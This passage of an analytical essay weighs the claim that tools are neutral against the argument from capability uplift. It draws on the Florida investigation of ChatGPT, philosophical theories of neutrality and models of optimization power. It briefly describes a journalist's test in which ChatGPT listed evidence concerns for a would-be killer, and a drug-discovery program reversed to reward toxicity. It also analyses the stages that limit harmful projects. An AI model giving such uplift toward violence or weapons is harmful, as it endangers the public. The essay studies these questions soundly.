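# Capability Uplift and the Claim That a Tool's Danger Lies Only With Its Users

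## The neutral-tool claim and the argument from uplift

The neutrality claim is that a tool is not itself good, bad or dangerous, and that only its users make it so. People have said this about hammers, guns and satellite navigation, and they now say it about artificial intelligence (AI). One reply, the argument from uplift, is that some tools do part of their user's work, and the more a tool does, the less ability the user needs. If the work is harmful, the tool and its builders then seem to have a larger part in the harm, and it is harder to attribute all of the danger to the user.

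The best-known version of the claim is a slogan of the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby: "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." A gun can defend a life as well as take one, so on this view, as the essay *On Guns and other Devices* explains, all that matters is who uses it and for what. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes at second hand the linguist Noam Chomsky's remark that a hammer doesn't care whether its owner builds a house with it or crushes a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry has made the same point with GPS, which began as a means of launching nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. Few philosophers defend the claim at length (Joseph Pitt, who put the gun slogan in the title of a 2014 article, is an exception), and people more often assert it as obvious. Heyndels adds that developers can use the claim to evade responsibility for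 what their products do.

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, defended itself with a claim of this kind in April 2026. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had opened a criminal investigation into the company over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. According to Uthmeier, the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find the most people on campus. Prosecutors wanted to know whether the chatbot had aided or abetted the crime (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Kate Waters, replied that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime" and called it "a general-purpose tool" that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes (NPR, 2026, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over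 FSU shooting*). She added that the chatbot had given factual answers, available from public sources online, and had not encouraged anything illegal.

This goes further than the comparison with a hammer, which cannot answer questions. The remark about public sources concerns what the gunman could have learned without ChatGPT, and the remark about encouragement concerns whose idea the crime was. Uthmeier disagreed and said that his prosecutors would have brought a murder charge against a person who gave the same answers. In May the widow of one of the dead sued. She argues, according to Martin's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026), that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to look into a plan for imminent harm. The wider dispute continues. *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*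 (ABC News, 2026) reported that in early December 2026 a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards against the planning of gun violence.

Outside the courts, some arguments about AI as a whole follow the slogan's pattern. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) writes that he is less afraid of AI killing everyone than of "my fellow humans using AI" to kill and harm each other. Andrew Feldman, who runs the AI chip company Cerebras and so has a financial interest in the subject, told an audience in October that every powerful technology raises the problem of what happens "in the hands of bad people". Mullick (2026), in *Cerebras CEO pushes back on AI doomsday fears*, notes that Feldman also called for reasonable regulation. Feldman's remark about bad people attributes the harm to them, but it treats the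 technology's power as the reason to worry about them. Pope Leo XIV (2026) rejects the neutral-tool claim outright in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he calls technology "never neutral" on the ground that its inventors, funders, regulators and users all pass some of their own character on to it. These people do not all mean the same thing by "neutral", since some are talking about values and others about users' motives, blame or danger.

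### Optimizers, uplift and hazard

An optimizer is a system that searches among possibilities for ones that score well on a given target. A route planner, for example, compares the possible routes between two addresses to find a short one. The user supplies the addresses and does not need to know the roads.

The same thing happens with harder problems. Suppose a firm wants a glue that holds at high temperatures, and ten of the million possible recipes are good enough. Someone who knows no chemistry and mixes recipes at random will try about ninety thousand, on average, before finding a good one. A trained chemist can rule out nearly all of the million in advance and may need a few hundred attempts. Now suppose the untrained person has a program that predicts the strength of any recipe from its ingredients. If its predictions are accurate, it can score all million recipes and return the best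 ten, and the user only has to mix one. The program does the part of the job that used to require a chemist. The smaller the share of recipes that are as good as the one it finds, the greater its optimization power, which researchers often measure in bits.

The glue program is a design optimizer, which means it returns a design and takes no action in the world. A different system built around the same search could control a laboratory robot and the firm's purchasing account. It could then order supplies, test a batch, adjust the recipe and start again without anyone making a decision in between. The two systems differ in autonomy, the extent to which a system, rather than its user, chooses the means or the goals. A system that acts by itself might do damage that no user wanted, which is a separate problem for the neutrality claim. The uplift argument applies even to a tool that only gives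 answers when asked, the kind of AI system most like a hammer.

Chatbots fit the definition less neatly than the glue program does. A chatbot does an optimizer's job when a user asks for a plan that meets several conditions at once, because it finds one candidate among a great many and spares the user that work. But when a user asks which ammunition fits a certain gun, it only supplies a fact that the user could find in a reference book.

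Uplift is how much more a person can do with a tool than with the other means available. Those other means are the baseline, which in studies of AI is usually internet search. Uplift can therefore be small even when the tool is very good. If a cheap handbook already lists the ten good glue recipes, the program gives almost no uplift to anyone who can read. Without the handbook, it gives a great deal to a beginner and much less to the chemist, who would have found a recipe anyway and saves perhaps a month. OpenAI's point about public sources amounts to a claim that ChatGPT gave the gunman little or no uplift.

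Organizations use the word in different ways, which makes their statements hard to compare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several definitions:

- RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI.
- The British government's AI Safety Institute uses the term for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks with AI.
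- Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, has a similar focus, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gives no definition that would tell a researcher how to measure it.
- OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means the change in a model's performance from one version to the next.

The guidelines propose a standard form for claims about uplift. Each claim has to state who the participants were, what task they did, what access to AI they had, how much their results changed, over what period, and compared with what. The comparison comes from a randomized trial, in which researchers assign some participants to work with the AI and the rest to work without it. The difference between the groups' results is the estimate of uplift. Uplift figures go out of date because, as researchers who have run such trials report, the baseline of what people can do without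 the newest model keeps changing.

A tool's hazard is its expected harm, given who can get it and what defences are in place. Expected harm is the sum of all the harms that might happen, with the size of each multiplied by its probability. A rifle in a locked armoury is less hazardous than an identical rifle on open sale. Uplift can raise hazard by making an attempt to cause harm more likely to succeed, and good defences can lower it again.

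### The argument in six steps

The idea that a tool can matter by making skill unnecessary is much older than AI. On the American frontier people called guns "equalizers", because a weak person who knew how to pull a trigger could beat a strong one. *On Guns and other Devices* sees the same effect behind the gun controls of 17th-century Japan. Upper-class men there learned to kill with the sword from childhood, and aristocratic rule rested on their superiority as fighters. Guns threatened to let an untrained commoner kill a samurai, and the essay suggests that the new government collected the guns and took control of the gunmakers out of this fear. The fear didn't depend on commoners having become more vicious. Needing money can be a barrier too, just as needing skill can. A good rifle cost about $40 in the 1860s, many months of an unskilled worker's wages, whereas a far more powerful AK-47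 now sells for $30 in the combat zones of Africa.

A gun replaces strength and practice, but its user still has to do the thinking. The uplift argument extends this point to tools that also replace some of the thinking. It has six steps, each with its own condition.

1. A stronger optimizer does more of the work that a harmful project needs. For this to be true, searching and designing must make up a real part of such projects, and the optimizer must be as usable for harmful targets as for harmless ones.
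2. So the user needs less skill, time and knowledge. That follows if the user would otherwise have had to do this work, could not have got it done as easily by baseline means, and does not need just as much skill to run the tool and carry out its designs.
3. So more people can cause harm, or the same people can cause more. Here there must be people who want to do harm and whom a lack of skill, time or knowledge is holding back, and no other obstacle, such as scarce materials or an alert police force, may stop them anyway.
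4. So the tool contributes more to the harm. This step needs causal contribution (the part one factor plays in an outcome that several factors produce together) to come in degrees, and the tool's degree to rise with the share of the work it does.
5. So its makers bear more responsibility. The makers' responsibility must grow with the tool's contribution, even when an intervening choice, meaning a free and informed act by the user, comes between their work and the harm.
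6. So the neutrality claim weakens as optimization power grows. "Neutral" must then mean something that the tool's contribution, its hazard or its makers' responsibility can count against, and the earlier steps must go on holding as optimizers get stronger.

The second step conflicts most directly with how people ordinarily talk about tools. In *The real AI risk isn't what you think*, Roberts reports that Ken Purnell, an educational neuroscientist at CQUniversity in Australia, holds that the value of AI, like that of any tool, depends entirely on its user's skill and judgement. Someone who makes the uplift argument has to hold that a strong enough optimizer weakens this dependence.

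*When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) retells a 1993 murder case that shows how the steps fit together. James Perry, a street preacher who had never killed anyone, murdered three people for pay and followed at least 20 instructions from a book called *Hit Man*. The book's author had already done much of the planning, which a beginner could use. A representative of the victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting murder, and the publisher settled out of court for an undisclosed sum in the millions. The suit went from the help in the book to the publisher's liability, which is roughly the path from the first step to the fifth. But because the parties settled, no verdict established how much of the harm the publisher was responsible for.

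The book gave every reader the same instructions and, not being an optimizer, could not adapt them to a particular street or victim. McHugh thinks that a hired killer in 2026 might not need a book at all, and tested the idea on ChatGPT. In April it readily listed kinds of evidence that a killer would have to worry about, and in July it refused every version of the question. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can keep changing what the tool will do for existing users, whereas a printed manual stays the same once a reader has it. The fifth step has more support when the maker keeps that kind of control.

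The first three steps are empirical claims about what tools and people can do, so trials with human participants or records of actual crimes could count for or against them. The claim about causal contribution is partly theoretical, since two people can agree on every event in the Perry case and still disagree about how much the book contributed. Responsibility is a moral and legal question, so someone can consistently accept that a tool puts harm within reach of more people and still deny that its makers are to blame. The fifth step also leaves open whether the makers' extra responsibility reduces the user's share or leaves it undiminished. The *Hit Man* case looks more like the latter, since the publisher paid and both Perry and the man who hired him went to prison for life.

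## What "neutral" can mean

People who call a tool neutral may be making any of four claims, and disproving one does not necessarily disprove the others. Gas chambers, for example, count as neutral under one claim but are a standard counterexample to another.

- The value version holds that an artifact cannot itself contain, or embody, moral values such as safety or cruelty.
- The preference version holds that a technology can have bad effects on balance only if its users have vicious preferences or do not know what they are doing.
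- The hazard version holds that the danger of a tool depends only on who its users are. With the same users and the same defences, a different tool would be neither more nor less dangerous.
- The blame version holds that when someone does harm with a tool, the user alone is to blame, and its maker is not.

*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) divides the meanings of "neutral" differently. It says the word can mean that a technology has many purposes, that it is neutral before anyone uses it, or that it merely applies a value-free science. Having many purposes is better seen as a reason people give for neutrality than as a separate kind of neutrality. Someone who sees that a hammer has many uses may conclude that the hammer holds no values, or may draw the different conclusion that only the murderer is to blame for a murder committed with it.

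In the interviews behind *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a participant called Paul says there is "no such thing as bias in an AI", which is close to the value version. Another participant, Raymond, fears that an AI built as a mere tool, with no power to refuse, would let ill-intentioned people do massive harm. His fear conflicts with the hazard version but not with Paul's remark, so both could be right.

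### Values in artifacts

Joseph Pitt's 2014 article is the best-known defence of the value version. Heyndels states the version in its strongest form, as the claim that artifacts necessarily embody no moral values. A single possible artifact that did embody one would refute it, even if hammers and most other tools do not. Pitt's argument has two premises:

1. If an artifact embodied moral values, people would have to be able to identify those values empirically from the artifact.
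2. People cannot identify moral values empirically from artifacts.

Pitt concludes that artifacts embody no values, or embody them only in a trivial sense. His argument for the second premise uses the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. According to the political theorist Langdon Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses, to keep black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but philosophers on both sides still use it. Pitt imagines being asked to find the racism in the blueprint for an overpass. The blueprint gives the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing on it marks either number as a value. The finished bridge doesn't show a value either, since it is made of stone and pavement, and a value has no colour or weight.

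Pitt also defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. Under this definition, a bridge cannot hold values because it cannot endorse anything. Even if artifacts did hold values, it would be hard to say whose they were. The football stadium at Virginia Tech, for example, may mean prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to the players.

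Miller (2021) attacks both premises in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*. Miller's objection to the first is that some designs work well because people overlook the values in them. High bars that divide a city bench into single seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, and most passers-by notice only a bench. Heyndels finds this unconvincing, because a value that is hard to identify is still identifiable. A programmer might learn from Twitter's code whether it promotes its owner's posts, even though someone who cannot program never will.

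Miller's more important reply is to the second premise. Miller argues that an artifact embodies a value if its function is laden with that value, it needs certain physical features to perform the function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. This gives Pitt a way to distinguish the two numbers on the blueprint. Engineering explains the depth of the roadbed, but on Winner's account only the wish to keep buses out explains the height of the overpass. The furnaces of the Nazi death camps are another case. The philosopher Eric Katz observed that they had extra chambers for speed, no ornament, and no means of keeping the ashes of different people apart, a combination that an ordinary crematorium would have no use for.

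Miller also denies that such values are trivial. Pitt argues that all human decisions involve values, so technology isn't special just because engineers' decisions do too. But a bridge outlasts the people who decided on it. If Winner's story is true, the overpasses went on excluding bus passengers long after most Americans had turned against segregation.

Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but thinks that a defender of neutrality could accept most of these examples and still insist that concrete and steel are what they are regardless of human purposes. For Heyndels, this defense wrongly treats an artifact as only a physical object. A car can malfunction and a hammer can be a bad hammer, but masses and shapes alone are not enough to determine what counts as malfunctioning, so a full description has to include the artifact's function.

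Researchers routinely identify functions. Biologists work out what an organ is for, historians use documents to find out what a designer wanted, and sociologists find functions that nobody intended, such as the way a totem pole strengthens a group's sense of identity. Heyndels argues that because functions can be morally good or bad, identifying them is also a way to identify values. The value an artifact embodies may change if people mostly use it for something other than its designer's purpose. In 2009, a video showed an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's, and Heyndels suggests that technologies like this go against fairness even if nobody meant them to.

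Heyndels's reply is harder for Pitt to dismiss than Miller's, because Heyndels accepts the demand for empirical evidence and tries to meet it. A follower of Pitt can still say that the historian has only discovered what Moses valued. Heyndels allows that embodied values derive from people's intentions, or from their culpable failure to notice inequality, so part of the dispute is about whether to locate a purpose in the object or in the person behind it. In *The Ethics of Technology*, Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) compare chapters by Pitt and an opponent, David Morrow, from Robson and Tsou's 2023 collection. They find Pitt's case more coherent and more useful in practice.

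Uplift makes no difference to most of this debate. If Pitt is right, a program that designs poisons embodies no more values than a brick does, however good its designs are. Miller's principle covers features that have no other reasonable justification. It does not apply to a more accurate version of the introduction's glue program, because the added accuracy helps find better glue. Miller also identifies values from design documents, but the values recorded in them need not change when a tool becomes more powerful. Heyndels looks at what designers intended, what users do and whether the artifact contributes to an injustice, and a gain in power need not change any of these. A tool can also embody a value without giving much uplift. One of the clearest examples in the literature is the divided bench, which hardly enables anyone to do anything.

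Even the AI-specific case against neutrality does not depend on power. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) start from a view much like Pitt's, that values rank the options in a decision. They argue that an artificial agent's computational model can hold moral values because the agent, unlike a bridge, makes decisions.

Uplift does matter here on one account. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, holds that an artifact embodies a value if it gives people an ability that there is reason to welcome or oppose. An AK-47 makes killing easy, and there is reason to oppose that, so the rifle has negative value whatever its designer intended. This account seems to apply too widely, since it is possible to kill someone with a spoon. Klenk responds by considering how many people would have the ability, how likely they would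 be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are.

These questions are close to those in a study of uplift, and a tool that let many more people kill would do worse on them. But Klenk asks what people can do with the artifact, without subtracting what they could have done without it. In a country where everyone already owned a rifle, one more AK-47 would give almost no uplift, but it would still make killing easy. So a tool's uplift and its value on Klenk's account can differ, although they will often rise together.

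### Vicious and ignorant users

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, states the preference version precisely in order to argue against it, and calls it the Value Neutrality Thesis. According to the thesis, the invention of a technology can have bad consequences, on balance, only if people have vicious preferences that affect how they use it, or if users with minimally decent preferences act out of ignorance. Likewise, it can have good consequences only if users have decent preferences, or if vicious users act out of ignorance.

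A preference is vicious, in this sense, if a person deserves condemnation simply for having it, such as a wish to see an innocent person hurt. All other preferences are minimally decent. This low standard allows ordinary impatience and an unwillingness to keep making large sacrifices for strangers. Only preferences that affect how people use the technology count. A wish to stay dry is relevant to umbrellas, for example, but a liking for pizza usually is not.

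The clause on ignorance covers cases like thalidomide, an anti-nausea drug. The people who invented and took it may have wanted nothing bad, but they did not know about its disastrous side effects. Through ignorance, an act with a bad motive can also have a good result. Morrow imagines someone who shoots a stranger for the thrill of it, unaware that the stranger was about to bomb a market.

Morrow then sets out the best argument for the thesis. An invention affects the world only when someone uses it, or when others react to the possibility that someone will. A user intends to bring about some effect, which is either good or bad on balance, and the user either knows this or does not. That leaves four cases:

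| Effect on balance | The user knows | The user does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Vicious preferences explain it | Ignorance explains it |
| Good | Decent preferences explain it | Ignorance explains it |

In every case the explanation lies with the user. The argument does not depend on which technology is used, so if it works for one, it works for all of them.

The top-left case is the doubtful one. The argument infers that a user who knows the effect is bad desires something bad, but people often foresee effects that they do not want. Commuters, for example, know that their cars add to the traffic. Morrow's own counterexamples rely on this difference between foreseeing and wanting, since they concern decent people whom a new technology leads to a bad result, such as fishing crews who empty a sea with industrial gear.

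Under the thesis, even the Nazi gas chambers count as neutral. Morrow accepts that it is hard to think of an innocent use for them, and their effects were foreseeable. But those effects depended on the vicious preferences of Hitler and his subordinates, without which nobody would have built or used the chambers. The thesis requires only this dependence, so it sets no limit on how much harm a neutral technology may do or how narrow its purpose may be. Miller and Heyndels both treat the chambers as artifacts that embody evil values. This doesn't contradict Morrow, because an object can have an evil purpose and still need evil people to build and use it.

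For the same reason, uplift does not refute the preference version when the user is malicious. James Perry, who followed the instructions in *Hit Man*, was willing to kill three people for money. The thesis fits those murders equally well whether the book supplied a tenth of the planning or nearly all of it. A better tool could increase the number of murders, but a vicious preference would still be behind each one. The thesis is also about a tool's overall effects. A tool that helps a few murderers and cures a common disease may do more good than harm, and evidence of uplift for the murderers would not show otherwise.

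This protects the preference version from the uplift argument but leaves it with little bearing on real populations. Morrow similarly complains that defenders of neutrality who count ordinary selfishness and impatience as vices are in effect claiming that technology would be neutral in a world of saints. Morrow compares this to saying that the problem with a toxic insecticide is people's susceptibility to it. Many people do have vicious preferences, and Morrow adds that we can therefore sometimes predict, in principle, that an invention will make the world worse.

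### Danger with the users held fixed

Suppose that in a city of a million people, one in a thousand would empty a bank's safe if they could, and one in a thousand knows how to open it. If willingness and skill are unrelated, a thousand people are willing and about one of them is also able. Then a shop starts selling a cheap device that opens any safe, and all thousand willing people become able. There are now about a thousand times as many potential thieves, even though nobody has become greedier and the bank has the same guards.

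The hazard version is false in this example, because the danger changed while the users stayed the same. The preference version is still true, because every theft would need a greedy thief. People who defend neutral tools often move from one to the other. They point out that without bad users there would be no harm, and they conclude that the danger lies only with the users. The arithmetic shows why this does not follow. The number of potential thieves is the population multiplied by the share who are willing and the share who are able:

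*potential thieves = population × willing share × able share*

Harm requires someone who is both willing and able to cause it, so the need for a bad user does not show that the tool makes no difference.

Uplift means a change in what the same person can do. If a tool gives real uplift to people who want to do harm, and nothing else stops them, the hazard version is false of that tool. Whether the uplift is real is a question of fact. If OpenAI is right that the Florida gunman could have found ChatGPT's answers in public sources, those answers may have added little danger. The chatbot could still add more danger when someone asks for something harder to find.

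A defender could avoid the conclusion by counting users' abilities as part of who they are, so that someone who owns the device is a different kind of user from someone who does not. But the hazard version would then be true only by definition, because any change a tool made to people's abilities would count as a change in the people.

Brey (2018) describes a view close to the hazard version, that technological products are neutral with respect to their consequences and only how people use them matters. Brey thinks this view works only for simple, versatile tools like hammers, and that most products are complex devices with dedicated uses. The hammer may be a persuasive example for a different reason, which is that it provides little uplift. It is a better weapon than a bare fist, but a murderer without one could use a stone or a piece of pipe, so the baseline is high and the hammer adds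 little danger. A system that answers questions on any subject is at least as versatile as a hammer, but for some tasks there may be no easy substitute, so its versatility does not make it safe.

*On Guns and other Devices* makes the point for whole societies: a place where guns circulate freely is different from one that strictly controls them. Some philosophers go further and say that a gun changes the person who holds it. Peter-Paul Verbeek writes that it makes its holder a potential gunman. Miller is sympathetic to Verbeek's approach but warns that experiences differ. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, recalled that carrying a gun as a teenager felt like becoming a superhero. The uplift argument depends on what people can do with the tool, which researchers can test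 without settling whose experience is typical.

### From contribution to blame

The gun lobby's slogan is partly about blame. Pitt uses it this way too. He argues that machines do not make anyone do anything, and that talk of values in technology lets people shift responsibility to their tools. Miller replies that the evasion "cuts both ways", because arms companies and dealers avoid responsibility for the consequences by calling their products neutral. At the Nuremberg trials Albert Speer, Hitler's former architect and armaments minister, presented himself as concerned only with the technical side of buildings. He later wrote that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their work, and that technology's seeming neutrality had left them without scruples.

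Both sides can agree that it makes no sense to blame a machine. Heyndels, who thinks that artifacts can embody values, says that human beings are the proper targets of responsibility, and that their creations should remind them of it. But the blame version also clears the people who made the machine. The two claims are easy to confuse. Florida prosecutors were investigating OpenAI, but its spokesperson replied that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime.

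Uplift alone does not refute the blame version, because it is evidence about causes, and Morrow separates causal responsibility for a technology's effects from moral responsibility for them. A locksmith who teaches an evening class may have contributed to a student's burglary without having done anything wrong. An argument from uplift to blame therefore requires a further premise about responsibility.

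The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed a strong premise of this kind, which *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies to AI tools that attack computer systems. He holds that everyone causally relevant to a morally significant outcome is fully responsible for it by default, whatever they intended, although other considerations can override this. The paper also examines whether toolmakers can meet the usual conditions for blame, namely that they could reasonably foresee the consequences and had enough power to prevent them.

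Its example separates uplift from blame neatly. Someone writes an attack tool that relies on a language model. Later a user swaps in a different model, or the company that provides the model upgrades it, and the combination can now do things beyond the tool's original scope. The toolmaker has not changed a line of code. The tool is still one of the causes of whatever happens next, but the case for blaming its maker is weaker. Here uplift has risen and the maker's blame for the new uses has not risen with it. (The company that upgraded the model is in a different position, since it chose to make the change.)

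The blame version matters to inventors because it seems to absolve them of the ill effects of their creations and to support a policy of open innovation. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) says that neutrality gives them "great succour" for these reasons. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi read Morrow's 2023 chapter, which rejects neutrality, as placing responsibility mainly on designers and developers. Morrow is more cautious in the 2013 article, which says that the failure of the Value Neutrality Thesis does not settle what inventors owe. It might still be a bad idea for society to hold them liable for the consequences of their inventions, or to require them to weigh costs and benefits before they start.

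Morrow gives two reasons. The first is that the effects of a technology are extremely hard to predict. A forecaster would have to know what people want, how the invention will change their behaviour far into the future, and how it will interact with other technologies that do not yet exist. The second is that penalties would discourage invention. An engineer who expected punishment for misuses she could not envision might reasonably decide not to build anything new. Morrow does not consider these reasons decisive, and thinks opponents of more control over research must now work harder to justify their position.

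Prediction is less of a problem for a maker who has tested a tool for a particular harmful use and found that it helps, because the maker doesn't need to forecast the distant future to know about that effect. But a rule that penalized makers for what their own tests revealed could still discourage them from testing.

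## How a stronger optimizer takes over the user's work

How much of a harmful project a stronger optimizer can take over depends on the work involved. If the project is only a search for a rare design, a good tool can make success almost certain for a user who would otherwise almost certainly fail. But the same tool may leave the user almost as likely to fail as before if the project also requires getting materials and doing manual work.

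### Optimization power in bits

The usual measure of optimization power comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. His blog post *Optimization* (2008) introduces the idea with a Toyota Corolla. Of all the ways to arrange the car's atoms, hardly any would give a vehicle that runs, and fewer still would give one as good as a Corolla. So the engineers who designed it had to find one of these rare arrangements among an enormous number of possibilities.

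A month later, Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) set out the definition again, along with its difficulties. The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a way of counting them. Optimization power is then the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached:

*optimization power in bits = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)*

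In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 blog post, reaching the second-best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits of optimization, because a random pick would do at least as well one time in four. Each further bit halves that chance, so an optimizer with 20 bits can hit a target that a random pick would hit about one time in a million. The glue program from the introduction, which picked the best ten recipes out of a million, has about 17 bits.

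Suppose that exactly one of 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible designs works, and that the user can test 1,000 of them. Testing at random gives the user about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Then the user gets a tool that returns 1,024 candidates, including the one that works. The tool has narrowed the search by a factor of 2²⁰, or 20 bits. With the same 1,000 tests, the user's chance of success is now 1,000 in 1,024, or about 98%.

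Finding the one working design takes 30 bits. The tool supplies 20 and the user's tests supply the other 10. The user does the same amount of testing as before, but without the tool that testing was almost useless.

While the chance of success is small, each extra bit doubles it. A tool with 10 bits would raise it to about one in a thousand, and a tool with 20 bits would raise it to 98%. Beyond that, a stronger optimizer mostly saves time. A tool with 30 bits would return the single working design, which would save the user about 500 tests on average. Bits beyond 30 would add nothing for this target, so uplift does not keep growing with optimization power.

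The example also assumes that the tool's list includes the working design. If that is true only half the time, the user's chance of success falls to 49%. A user who tests all 1,000 designs and finds nothing will not know whether the list left out the working design or the tests missed it.

### The stages that a design tool leaves alone

Most harmful projects involve more than a search. Suppose one has three stages, such as designing a device, building it and using it, and a beginner has a 1% chance of completing each. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all three is one in a million. A tool that makes the design stage certain to succeed raises this a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand. The beginner will still almost certainly fail, and no improvement in the design tool can change that, because the other two stages limit the overall chance of success.

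Economists have studied production of this kind since *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) described processes in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the result. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In Kremer's model, output rises steeply with skill because a skilled worker's advantages at each task multiply. The same multiplication affects how much each user gains from a design tool. Someone with a 90% chance at each of the other two stages, but only 1% at design, starts with a 0.8% chance overall. The tool raises it to 81%. This is the same hundredfold increase the beginner got, but it adds about 80 successes in every hundred attempts, compared with about one in every ten thousand for the beginner.

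The introduction's picture of a tool as an "equalizer", taken from the American frontier, fits only when the tool supplies what was holding weak users back by its absence. If they lack several things and the tool supplies one, it helps people who already have the rest the most.

The three-stage example leaves out two complications. One is that a person who no longer has to work on the design can spend that time on the other stages. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models workers who have a fixed amount of time and concentrate on the remaining tasks when a machine takes over one. If the extra attention raised the beginner's chances at each of the other two stages from 1% to 1.5%, the overall chance would rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 4,400, which is still poor.

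The other complication is the order of the steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models a firm whose product requires a sequence of steps. AI can take over a run of neighbouring steps as a "chain", sometimes including a step in the middle that a person would do better. The gains therefore depend on how many steps are suited to AI and whether those steps are next to each other. The model is about ordinary firms, but if it carries over, a project that alternates between the computer and the workshop would gain less from AI than one with all its computer work in a single block.

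A design optimizer usually leaves the physical stages to the user. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a biological design made with AI is a digital prediction, which does no physical harm until someone produces it. That person has to get materials, perhaps from suppliers who check their customers, make the thing, which takes hands-on skill, and then carry out the plan without being stopped. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a large gap between using AI to specify a dangerous design and executing it in a laboratory, especially for people without relevant expertise. It separates "real uplift" at the bench from uplift in knowledge, which most earlier studies measured.

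### Skill, time and knowledge

Skill, time and knowledge are separate barriers to an activity, and a tool can lower one without lowering the others. A textbook gives its reader knowledge but little skill. A faster computer saves time for someone who already knows what to compute. A design optimizer saves search time and replaces some of an expert's knowledge, but it provides little of the skill needed to measure, mix or assemble the result.

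Some knowledge is hard to pass on because nobody has written it down. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds of this "tacit" knowledge. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as how to handle a pipette. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that people could put into words but usually don't. "Communal" tacit knowledge comes from combining many specialists' expertise. Sandbrink expects AI assistants to help more with the weak and communal kinds than with the somatic kind, although better laboratory robots might eventually make the somatic kind less necessary.

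The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo illustrates the difference between having instructions and being able to follow them. Its lead biologist was a trained virologist with access to relevant written protocols, but the cult's attempts to make biological weapons failed. Sandbrink thinks the biologist might have succeeded with an AI assistant to answer his questions and help with troubleshooting, while noting that the cult had other problems. If Sandbrink is right, the biologist lacked this kind of help rather than a better design or a fact from a book, and a design optimizer would not have supplied it.

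Even at the stages where a tool helps most, the user has to contribute something. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) presents a formal model of that contribution. In the model, tools substitute for implementation skill, such as the ability to do calculations or make drawings, but they do not substitute in the same way for two kinds of judgement. Opportunity judgement is the ability to see that something could be started or improved. Payoff judgement is the ability to know what to do in a given situation, as when a doctor who has a diagnosis must choose a treatment.

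In the simplest version of the model, a worker improves a product in rounds. In each round the worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ, and the process ends the first time the worker fails to spot one. If each improvement is worth *M* after subtracting the cost of the effort, the expected value of the whole process is

*V = γM / (1 − γ)*

Suppose two workers have equal implementation skill, but one has γ = 0.5 and the other has γ = 0.9. If *M* is 1, the first can expect a total of 1 and the second a total of 9. A tool that raises *M* to 2 for both workers adds 1 to the first worker's expected total and 9 to the second's. The tool makes good judgement more valuable, because a person who sees more opportunities has more occasions to use the tool.

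Agrawal and colleagues conclude that as a tool improves, it may at first reduce inequality between workers, because it replaces the implementation skill that experts had and beginners lacked. Later, inequality may grow again, because differences in judgement matter more. They discuss wages and productivity, not harm. But the same pattern would complicate the second step of the uplift argument, since a user of a very strong tool might need little implementation skill and still do badly for lack of judgement.

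The user of a design optimizer only has to define the target and check the results. Defining the target means stating what counts as a good design in terms the program can score, and if the user gets this wrong, the program searches efficiently for the wrong thing. Checking the results means judging whether they are right. In the search example, only one of the 1,024 candidates the tool returned worked, and the user had to be able to identify it. Generative AI may take over some of this work too, and Agrawal and colleagues note that it provides aspects of both types of judgement. The wish to do harm would still have to come from somewhere, but a user might no longer need to know how to turn it into a target.

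### A drug-discovery program with its target reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines, showed how easily a harmful target can replace a harmless one. The organizers of an arms control conference in Switzerland asked the company to speak about how others might misuse such software. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health and had never thought about misuse before. To prepare the talk, they reversed one function of their software so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it.

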